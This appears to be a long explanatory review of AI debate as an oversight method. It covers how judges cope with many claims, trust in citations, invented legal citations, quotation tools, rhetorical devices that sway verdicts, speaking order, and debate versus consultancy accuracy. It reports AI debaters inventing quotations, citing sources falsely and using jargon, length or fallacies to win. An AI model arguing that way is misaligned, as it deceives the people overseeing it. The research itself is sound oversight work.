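Suppose the judge has 14 minutes for checking, enough for seven claims picked at random, and one claim in five is false. The seven checks will find about 1.4 false claims on average, whether the arguer made 12 claims or 37. But 12 claims include about 2.4 false ones, so about one goes undetected. An arguer with the same error rate who makes 37 claims makes about 7.4 false ones, and about six go undetected.

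About a fifth of each arguer's checked claims turned out to be false, so a careful judge would discount the unchecked ones by the same proportion. A judge who instead counts the claims that nobody has disproved will credit the long-winded arguer with about 36 claims and the brief one with about 11.

Many of the questions that oversight is meant for take longer than two minutes to check. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched each question for about 20 minutes and were still no more accurate than the model they were checking. At 20 minutes per claim, checking 37 claims would take more than 12 hours.

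### When the opponent is just as fast

Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on people who heard only one side. In a debate between two AI systems, both can write hundreds of words in a second, so neither can win just because the other runs out of time to type. If the number of claims is what persuades a judge, and the judge compares the two sides' totals, equal numbers would cancel out. Belluzzo and colleagues included opponents and third-party raters and found an AI about even with experienced people, but they tested an older model in a different format. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues directly varied the length of arguments in debates where the other side replied.

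A fast opponent can also save the judge time. If it checks all 37 claims and honestly disputes only the false ones, the judge needs to check only about seven, which takes 15 minutes instead of 74. This is the most important thing debate adds, and it requires an opponent that can find errors as well as write quickly.

A dishonest opponent can abuse the same power by disputing all 37 claims, even when most are true, and adding 37 of its own. The judge then has 74 claims to check, which takes nearly two and a half hours. An AI's ability to write a rebuttal in under a second doesn't help the judge, who still has to decide whether the rebuttal is right.

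Even when both sides argue at the same speed, refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it. Suppose a claim takes 30 words to state and 60 to refute, and each side has 300 words. A debater can make ten claims, but the opponent can refute only five. Under the convention of competitive debating, the other five would count as conceded. Without a word limit, the opponent could refute all ten in 600 words, but the judge would have to read 900 words in total. Word limits therefore save the judge time but leave some claims unanswered, so a debate needs a rule for whether unanswered claims count as conceded.

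The original proposal for AI debate tries to avoid this trade-off by having the debaters narrow their disagreement. In the example with prime numbers, the judge only has to test one number. A similar approach can work for any argument whose conclusion depends on every step, because the opponent can defeat the argument by showing that one step fails, however many steps it has.

Many arguments consist of separate reasons, so refuting one leaves the others intact. If someone gives 37 reasons for a policy, an opponent can attack the one that seems to matter most, or show that several are false and suggest that the rest are no better. Either way, the judge has to decide how much the remaining reasons are worth without checking most of them.

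## Do citations and quotations help judges find the truth?

A judge who cannot check every claim may give more weight to those that come with a source. A reference can help an arguer in three ways. It can signal effort, since someone who cites a book has presumably looked at it. It can show the judge where to check the claim. And it can commit the arguer to a specific source, so that anyone who reads the source can expose a false report of it.

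Checking and binding depend on what the source contains, so they can help the side that is right. A judge learns little from signs of effort, such as polish or length, once a language model can produce references with almost no effort.

### Citations that nobody opens

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, and others got citations to pages picked at random from those for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a numeral, and participants saw the page's address only if they moved the mouse over it.

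Participants' trust in answers averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. Participants checked citations in only 193 (about 10%) of the 1,976 answers that had them.

After adjusting for demographics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. People could tell a random citation from a relevant one only by checking it, and they checked only a tenth of answers. For checking to explain the whole gap, trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points each, but checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Much of the gap may therefore be chance variation between the groups. The main result is also less certain than it seems, because the analysis treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent.

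People who checked citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because people who doubt an answer are more likely to check. Those who found a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less.

In everyday use, people open sources even less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 American adults in 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits. For many of those searches, the summary probably didn't need checking.

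But people may not check much even when asked to assess an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Their satisfaction with the answers was still mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but evaluating accuracy is closer to a judge's task than ordinary searching is.

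People may not report their habits accurately. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

### What a reader would find

Many citations don't fully support the claims they are attached to. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,649 citations that AI agents gave for biomedical claims, all to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an automated checker found that around half of the cited statements in Google's AI summaries on medical questions lacked adequate support from their sources. A judge who only confirmed that the sources existed would have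 missed all these problems.

AI systems cite more reliably when they can search. *MagTrace* (2026), a study of AI systems that extract the magnetic properties of materials from research papers, scored citations on whether the cited paper existed, was eligible and supported the claim. The score rose from 0.425 when a model cited from memory to 0.812 when it could search once.

A model may cite a source that its statement did not come from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes research by van Dort and Heuss on a model that retrieves documents before answering. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

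Frequent citation is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots answering questions about the news and found no significant link between how often they cited sources and how often they were right, though six systems are too few to rule out a moderate link. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

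A second check can catch many of these errors. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined AI systems' claims that an existing paper came close to answering a new research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones, but also three of the 12 correct ones. In a debate, a system that is trying to win has little reason to correct its own claims, but its opponent has a reason to check them.

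A reference therefore constrains an arguer only if someone is likely to check it and the penalty for a false one is large enough. If an undetected false reference gains an arguer one point and someone checks one reference in ten, the penalty for getting caught must be more than nine points for the arguer to lose points on average by using false references. Making references easier to check lowers the penalty needed. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested showing relevant excerpts next to an AI system's answer, so that readers wouldn't have to search the source themselves.

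### Quotations checked by software

The debates about science fiction stories used excerpts in this way. Michael and colleagues set up the quotation tool as follows:

1. A debater includes passages from the story, which the judge can't read, in a speech.
2. The software highlights the certified passages in yellow, so the judge knows that they match the story word for word.
3. A panel beside the debate shows both sides' quotations in the order in which they appear in the story.
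4. The judge treats the highlighted text as evidence and everything else as argument.

The tool guarantees that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean. Imagine a debate about whether an engineer named Mara cut a spaceship's power cable. The story contains this passage:

> "I cut the cable," Mara told the captain. It was a lie. She had been asleep when the lights went out, and she was protecting her brother.

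One debater quotes only the first sentence and argues that Mara confessed. The software confirms that the quotation is authentic. The other debater then quotes "It was a lie. She had been asleep when the lights went out." The panel shows this quotation after the confession, so the judge can see that the confession was false. Without an opponent, the judge would have seen only the first quotation and reached the wrong answer.

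A rough calculation shows how much an opponent's reply can help the judge. Suppose a debater with the right answer can find a convincing quotation 90% of the time, and one with the wrong answer 60% of the time. A judge who starts at 50–50 and sees one convincing quotation should give that side a 60% chance of being right. Now suppose the opponent can expose 80% of the misleading quotations and none of the fair ones. A quotation that survives the reply should raise the chance to about 88%.

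The judges' mistakes fit this account. Judges made fewer mistakes in debates than in consultancies, where nobody could supply the missing text. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in consultancies with human advisers to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In debates between people, they attributed 46% of errors to the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of the mistakes in debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching answers, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning.

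Michael and colleagues expect that with more skill, debaters will miss less evidence and consultants will hide it better. To correct a misleading quotation, an opponent has to find the missing part, and the judge has to keep the debate open long enough to see it.

Some claims are also hard to support with quotations. A debater who says that the story never mentions a second saboteur can't prove it with a quotation, although an opponent could disprove it by quoting one line. A gradual change in a character might take dozens of lines to show. The researchers made single quotations less decisive by choosing questions that readers had said required more than one or two sentences of context.

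The full text of a story can settle a dispute about its plot, because what happens in a story depends only on the story. But a medical paper can be wrong even when a debater quotes it exactly and in context, so the judge also needs evidence about the paper, such as whether other researchers got the same result.

Quotations can mislead a judge if no software verifies them. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to argue against mathematical solutions before an AI judge. In one version, they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and its bluffs easily swayed the judge. The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations against it, but a simple text search would have been more reliable.

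### Invented citations in court

In court, each side has a reason to expose the other's false citations, and the judge can look up the cases. Generative AI has tested these checks. Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks legal decisions involving invented citations and other false material produced by AI. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

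Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases and that judges sometimes find them. Stanford CIS, a research centre, analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, but it grouped together errors identified by opposing lawyers and by courts, so its analysis doesn't show which group catches more.

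In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the opposing lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The case shows why a judge needs a copy of the source from someone other than the arguer. In the science fiction debates, quotations were checked against the original story.

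A party doesn't always stop citing fake cases when its opponent challenges them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the opposing lawyer found six non-existent cases in the opening brief. The party that cited them then cited more, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations.

Removing a false quotation can also leave the false claim in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to object again. A false paraphrase is harder to disprove than an invented quotation, because someone has to read and interpret the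 decision rather than just search it for the quoted words.

Sometimes nobody catches a fake citation in time. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then submitted a draft order that cited both cases as real, and the trial judge adopted it. The second lawyer's client appealed. The appeals court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error but held that he had lost the right to object because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

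Courts have begun to press lawyers to check their opponents' citations. In another California case, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which hadn't reported the fabrications. A Minnesota court complained that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. Debate training provides a similar incentive, since a debater who misses an opponent's false citation is more likely to lose.

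The database can't show how often this system works, because it contains only the errors somebody caught. It also doesn't clearly show whether the problem is shrinking. The number of recorded cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin largely credits to better AI tools. But obvious fakes could become rarer while real cases cited for the wrong point go unnoticed. A quick lookup shows whether a case exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

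Even if AI systems make errors less often, they may create more work for the people who check their citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents. The newer models, up to late 2025, cited more cases per document than the older ones, and the cases were less famous and harder to verify. If the person filing a document doesn't check its citations, that work passes to the opponent, the court's clerks and the judge.

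AI can take on some of that work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested AI checkers on 1,300 legal excerpts, many containing planted errors. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines that percentage with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 55%. This implies that only about four in ten alarms were correct. Newer models may do better, but a checker this inaccurate would leave a judge with many false alarms to sort through.

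### A rule against outside results

In the DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether a solution to a mathematics problem gave the right final answer. Neither the judge nor the players could use search, a calculator or code, so if a solution cited an impressive-sounding theorem, the judge couldn't check whether the theorem existed.

Kenton and colleagues told the judge that a solution could use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If it cited a more advanced result without a complete proof, the judge had to count the solution as wrong. They warned the judge that the solver might cite results that didn't exist, and left the judge to decide which results counted as advanced.

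The rule makes sense for a judge with no access to sources. Such a judge can't use a reference to an outside theorem to check the solution, and the reference doesn't commit the solver to anything the judge can read, so it can only make the solution look more authoritative. The experiment doesn't show how much the rule helped, because every version of the judge's instructions included it.

The rule's main drawback is that it rejects some correct answers. For example, a solver might use Mihăilescu's theorem, which implies that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive positive whole numbers that are both perfect powers. Its proof is long and far beyond a typical undergraduate course. A solver who cites the theorem and gets the right answer would lose, even though the judge's task is to decide whether the answer is right. Including the proof would satisfy the rule but give a weak judge many more steps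 to check. A solver might also get around the rule by presenting an advanced or invented result as a standard fact.

Outside mathematics, the rule would exclude much more. A debater who argues that a drug lowers blood pressure can't prove it from first principles and has to rely on trials that other people ran. If a judge counted every claim based on such trials as wrong, neither side could use the evidence most likely to settle the question.

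## What happens when one side of an AI debate gets a rhetorical advantage?

In a debate, an opponent's reply might cancel out a stylistic advantage, such as jargon or extra length. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University published a test of this with human judges. The lead researcher's project page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, describes the idea as checking whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves from one side of a debate to the other.

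### What the judges read

Two AI debaters argued over who was responsible for a minor crime or disappearance in one of four short detective stories. One accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Both had to keep to the story's facts but could interpret them freely.

The judges read six speeches, about 600 to 830 words in total, but not the story itself. In the speeches, each side described the scene, made its accusation and answered the other side. In a debate about a stolen diamond necklace, for example, marks in the bedroom carpet implicated Fiona, a guest in pointed heels. The other suspect, Colonel Barrow, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

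Each story had one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones. In an altered debate, one side's accusation and rebuttal used one of four devices:

- Anchoring: the debater kept returning to the facts in its opening speech and built the rest of its case around them.
- Fallacies: the debater relied on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation.
- Jargon: the debater used legal, forensic or technical terms that added no evidence.
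- Length: the debater used more words and detail than it needed, and gave an extra supporting reason.

In half of the altered debates, the debater accusing the culprit used the rhetorical device. In the other half, the debater accusing the innocent suspect used it. The opponent's speeches stayed word for word the same as in the unaltered debate, so the opponent could not point out a new fallacy or ask what a technical term meant. The devices might have worked less well against an opponent who could respond to the altered speeches.

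After a practice round, each person judged one debate. They had to open the speeches in order but could go back to earlier ones. Liu and colleagues analysed 369 verdicts, 72 on unaltered debates and 297 on altered ones, after excluding two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words per minute. Their preregistered plans did not include the reading-speed limit.

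### An 8.6-point shift

In the altered debates, judges chose the side with the device about 59% of the time. Each side had the devices equally often, so this figure would have been about 50% if they had made no difference. Liu and colleagues estimated the shift towards the altered side at 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

Moving a device from one side to the other changes the vote by twice that much. The first speaker won 67% of the verdicts when it had the device and 50% when its opponent had it.

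| Device | Judges | Shift towards the altered side | 95% interval | Judges who identified the altered side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone. With about 75 judges per device, a shift had to reach roughly 11 points to be significant. A study would need more than 250 judges per device to have a good chance of detecting an 8.6-point shift. The experiment supports the claim that these devices work as a group, but it can't show that jargon works by itself or that length works better than jargon.

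All four may also not be purely matters of presentation. The longer speeches contained an extra reason, and a judge isn't necessarily wrong to give it some weight. Tying an accusation to facts already presented can be good arguing too. Jargon and fallacies are clearer cases of style or bad reasoning winning votes. They had the two smallest estimates, although the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. Khan and colleagues had earlier seen an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, prefer longer arguments to shorter, more truthful ones.

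Overall judge accuracy was between 51% and 52% in both altered and unaltered debates, because the devices helped the debater accusing the culprit about as often as they hurt it. The published counts imply that accuracy was about 60% when that debater had the device and about 43% when its opponent did.

Even in the unaltered debates, these judges did only about as well as a coin toss, which is discouraging. They had only short speeches to go on, with no certified quotations and no chance to ask questions. A judge with so little evidence may rely on style more than one who can see that a claim is false.

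### What the shift means for a truthful debater

The effect of a device on accuracy depends on how often the truthful side would have won without it. Liu and colleagues' statistical model gives a way to estimate this. It is a logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β*X*

Here *p* is the chance that a judge chooses the first speaker, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. *X* is 1 if the first speaker has the device, −1 if the second speaker has it and 0 if neither does. The constant α sets the odds without a device, and β is the strength of the device. Liu and colleagues estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366. With these estimates, the first speaker has a 69.3% chance of winning with the device and a 52.0% chance when the second speaker has it. Half the difference is 8.6 percentage points.

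The same model can describe a debate between a truthful side and a false one if *p* now stands for the truthful side's chance of winning. In an evenly balanced debate, α is zero, and a shift of 8.6 points takes one side from 50% to 58.6%. This raises the odds from 1 to about 1.42, so β is the natural logarithm of 1.42, or about 0.35.

Now suppose the truthful side would win 60% of verdicts without any devices, which is odds of 1.5:

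1. If its opponent has the device, its odds fall to 1.5 / 1.42, or about 1.06. It wins about 51% of verdicts.
2. If it has the device itself, its odds rise to 1.5 × 1.42, or about 2.13. It wins about 68%.

A modest-looking shift can therefore remove nearly all of a truthful debater's lead. But the estimate is imprecise. The truthful side's share would fall from 60% to about 57% at one end of the confidence interval and to about 46% at the other.

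The model also implies that a strong case is less vulnerable to an opponent's rhetorical device. A truthful side that would otherwise win 90% of verdicts would still win about 86% against an opponent with the device. This estimate assumes that a device always multiplies the odds by the same amount, and the experiment was too small to test that assumption at different levels of difficulty.

If debaters used rhetorical devices regardless of whether they were right, the average damage would be small. The truthful side in the example would win 51% of verdicts half the time and 68% the other half, or about 60% overall. Accuracy falls when the untruthful side uses devices more, which seems likely if the truthful side has better evidence to present. If both sides use equally strong devices, the model suggests the effects cancel out, but no judge in the experiment saw such a debate.

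The model fits the unaltered debates poorly. It implies that judges would choose the first speaker 61% of the time, but they did so 71% of the time. When the first speaker had the device, its share was 67%, no higher than in the unaltered debates. Giving the device to the second speaker raised that speaker's share from 29% to 50%. The devices may work better for whoever speaks last, or first speakers may already have had most of the votes they could get. But only 72 people judged unaltered debates, so the true baseline could easily be close to 61%. The 8.6-point estimate depends much less on this baseline, because it comes mainly from comparing the two groups of altered debates.

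### Few judges noticed

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed biased arguing. In the altered debates, 55% said they had, compared with 49% in the unaltered ones. Only 88 of the 297 judges of altered debates (30%) correctly named the altered side, and 33 (11%) also named the device.

Some of those 88 were probably guessing. In the altered debates, 164 people reported bias, and if each had picked a side at random, about 82 would have been right. The comparison is rough because judges could also answer that both sides were equally biased or that they weren't sure, but it gives little reason to think that many people noticed the alteration.

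The 88 judges who correctly identified which side had the rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the device may have helped them discount it. But they were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be more willing to call it biased. The 88 were also no more accurate than the rest (52% against 51%). This isn't surprising, because the side with the device was right about half the time, so a judge who marks it down for its style will sometimes reject a correct answer.

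Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were, if anything, more likely to choose the altered side. Experience judging debates didn't reliably help. Judges who said they knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42% against 58%), but this was one of several such comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

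Two thirds of the judges explained their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of that gap came from the necklace story, where the heel marks did identify the thief. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Across all the altered debates, judges who relied on physical evidence still chose the side with the device 69% of the time.

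One judge wrote that the case against the colonel was more persuasive because his large pockets gave him a better opportunity than the carpet marks suggested. That side also had the longer speeches, but the judge cited only the evidence, so a reader of the explanation would have no sign that length might have mattered.

### Four stories and a filter

Each story appeared equally often with the device on either side, so an unusually easy or hard story can't explain the shift. But the confidence interval accounts only for the limited number of judges, not for how much the effect might vary from story to story, and four stories are too few to estimate that. The effect could be larger or smaller in a debate about medicine or mathematics.

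Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six AI models before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they rewrote it and tested it again. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetorical devices that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and devices chosen without this filter would probably have a smaller effect.

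By the same measure, the six AI models shifted by about 25 points in the debates that Liu and colleagues kept. The filter guaranteed that the AI verdicts would move, so this result doesn't show that AI judges are three times as easy to sway as people. A debater under pressure to win might do something similar to the filtering, by trying several versions of a speech and keeping the one that works. The experiment shows that such speeches can sway people, but the researchers had told the debaters which devices to use, so it doesn't show how often an AI system would find those devices by itself.

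### Does it help to speak first or last?

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any rhetorical device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the unaltered debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order, since the culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. But they never reversed the order within a story. The difference could therefore come from the stories, as the accuracy of the judges who explained their verdicts shows:

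| Story | The culprit's accuser spoke | Judge accuracy | Website readers who picked the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing quarterback | First | 72% | 84% |
| The diamond necklace | First | 66% | 53% |
| The stolen trophy | Second | 51% | 86% |
| The missing briefcase | Second | 29% | 58% |

The last column shows the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes for the two suspects on a mystery website where people read the whole story. If speaking order made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the culprit's accuser spoke first in both of the stories with the highest judge accuracy.

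Two findings suggest that order may have played some part. Website readers didn't find the second pair of stories harder, so the mysteries themselves don't explain why the judges did worse on them. And on the four unaltered debates, the six AI models chose the first speaker in only nine of 24 verdicts, while people chose the first speaker 71% of the time. If the first speakers had argued better, we might expect the models to have favoured them too. Neither point is strong, because an easy mystery can become hard when the debaters leave out a clue, and order may also sway AI judges.

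Other research on people has found the opposite pattern. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, gave mock jurors 12 pieces of evidence about a theft from a company safe and varied only the order. In their second experiment, with 332 people, jurors were about 25 points more likely to convict when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first. A smaller first experiment pointed the same way, but the difference in verdicts was not significant.

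The tasks differed in ways that might matter. Engel and colleagues didn't let jurors return to earlier evidence, which may have made the latest items easier to remember. But the judges of the detective debates could reread every speech. The jurors also read separate facts rather than two debaters answering each other. Earlier courtroom experiments had found advantages for both the first and the last position, so debate designers have no general rule to rely on.

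With AI judges, the side that speaks last has more often had the advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In the sequential version, the second debater read the first debater's speech before replying. If order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about half of each pair's 290 debates, and would rarely have won more than about 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half.

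A sequential debate gives the second speaker an extra chance to attack. If each side speaks three times, the second speaker can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, but the first speaker can answer only two. Nobody replies to the final speech, so a false claim there goes unchallenged.

Some of the second speaker's advantage may also have come from the first speaker's poor choice of side. The first speaker chose which answer to defend after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the model's usual answer, and models often switched to the answer that such a judge would like. But the real judge was not instructed to hold those views, and the models were less persuasive when they argued against their usual answers.

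Older experiments with AI judges give mixed evidence on whether speaking last is an advantage. *Debatrix* (2024) found that in debates between four teams, GPT-4 always picked one of the two teams that spoke later, usually the last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side spoke last. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that it made little difference whether debaters took turns or wrote at the same time.

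Researchers can keep speaking order from favouring one answer without knowing whether going first or second is the advantage. In their 2026 experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write each round without seeing the other's speech for that round. They then copied every debate with the speeches swapped, so that each answer came first equally often. Swapping doesn't work when the sides take turns, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers. For the detective stories, researchers would have to generate new debates with the other side opening. Those debates would also show whether the judges had favoured the first speaker or only the arguments that happened to come first.

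## Do people judge more accurately after hearing two AIs argue?

Rhetorical devices can shift verdicts, but a judge might still be more accurate with a debate than without one. Researchers compare debate with judging alone and with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Debate can do better than one of these alternatives and worse than the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges are right 80% of the time alone, 70% with an adviser who often misleads them, and 76% after a debate. Debate is then six points better than consultancy but four points worse than judging alone.

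### Stories that the judge cannot read

The first tests on people found no benefit. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and gave people without full access to the text short arguments for competing answers. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* tested one round of arguments, and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* added a second.

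Michael and colleagues took their science fiction questions from the same collection, but they let each debate run as long as the judge wanted and recruited skilled debaters. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Participants both debated and judged, and judges learned the correct answer after each debate so that they could improve.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single person advised the judge. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The best score anyone could expect was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies.

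The gap in accuracy is due to dishonest advisers, who deceived the judge 40% of the time. About half the advisers were honest, so judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest advisers, slightly more often than in debates. But judges couldn't know in advance which kind of adviser they had.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate no longer made judges more accurate than consultancy did. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. As an adviser, GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer. It also quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did.

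The four figures fit Michael and colleagues' expectation that more skilled arguers make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, but neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human results. The researchers also introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the set of participants changed during the study.

Khan and colleagues used only AI debaters, so they could vary the debaters' skill directly. They also used stories that judges couldn't read, and limited debates and consultancies to three rounds and 900 words. With GPT-4 Turbo arguing, people were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and two answers. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. The researchers chose the 21 human judges from 30 recruits for agreeing with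 one another and explaining their verdicts well, not for accuracy.

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write several versions of each speech, 16 in the main tests. Another model, which couldn't see the story, picked the version it expected a judge to find most convincing. The researchers then rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess, and gave each one separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. When a model debates a copy of itself, the copy with the right answer wins with probability

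*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Here *d* is the model's rating when it argues for right answers minus its rating when it argues for wrong ones. *P* is also the judge's expected accuracy, which is 50% when *d* is 0, 64% when *d* is 100 and 76% when *d* is 200. The gap between the two ratings widened as debaters became more persuasive overall, which explains why more persuasive debaters made their judges more accurate.

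### Tasks with no hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. When judges could see everything the debaters could, they were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered the question themselves. Debate's advantage over consultancy was also smaller than in earlier experiments. According to Carro and colleagues, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

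This was the same problem as in the invented example. A debate may protect a judge from a misleading adviser and still leave the judge less accurate than no discussion would. Michael and colleagues could largely ignore that possibility, because someone who hasn't read a story has almost no basis for judging it alone. But a judge can try to solve a mathematics problem, and may well do as well or better that way than after hearing a debate.

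### Judges who already hold an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges had no stake in the stories and no opinion about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had opinions about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Each person judged whether claims about the disease were true, spent about 11 minutes with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then judged them again. Judges could ask questions in both set-ups.

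Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies, where only one AI argues. Final accuracy was therefore about ten points higher with debate. The same 68 people gave all 896 verdicts, so the evidence is weaker than 896 independent verdicts would be. The researchers also ran debates about climate claims, but only with AI judges.

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and a non-significant 4.7 points among sceptics. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The difference came from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by about 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by five.

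AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5% after debates, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a persona, so being human gave judges no advantage in this experiment.

### From 41% to 58%

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published an experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden document. Two copies of the model argued over pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Each debater wrote three speeches of up to 100 words. The researchers told the judges not to look anything up.

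Among 92 people who each judged one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. Among 80 people in consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

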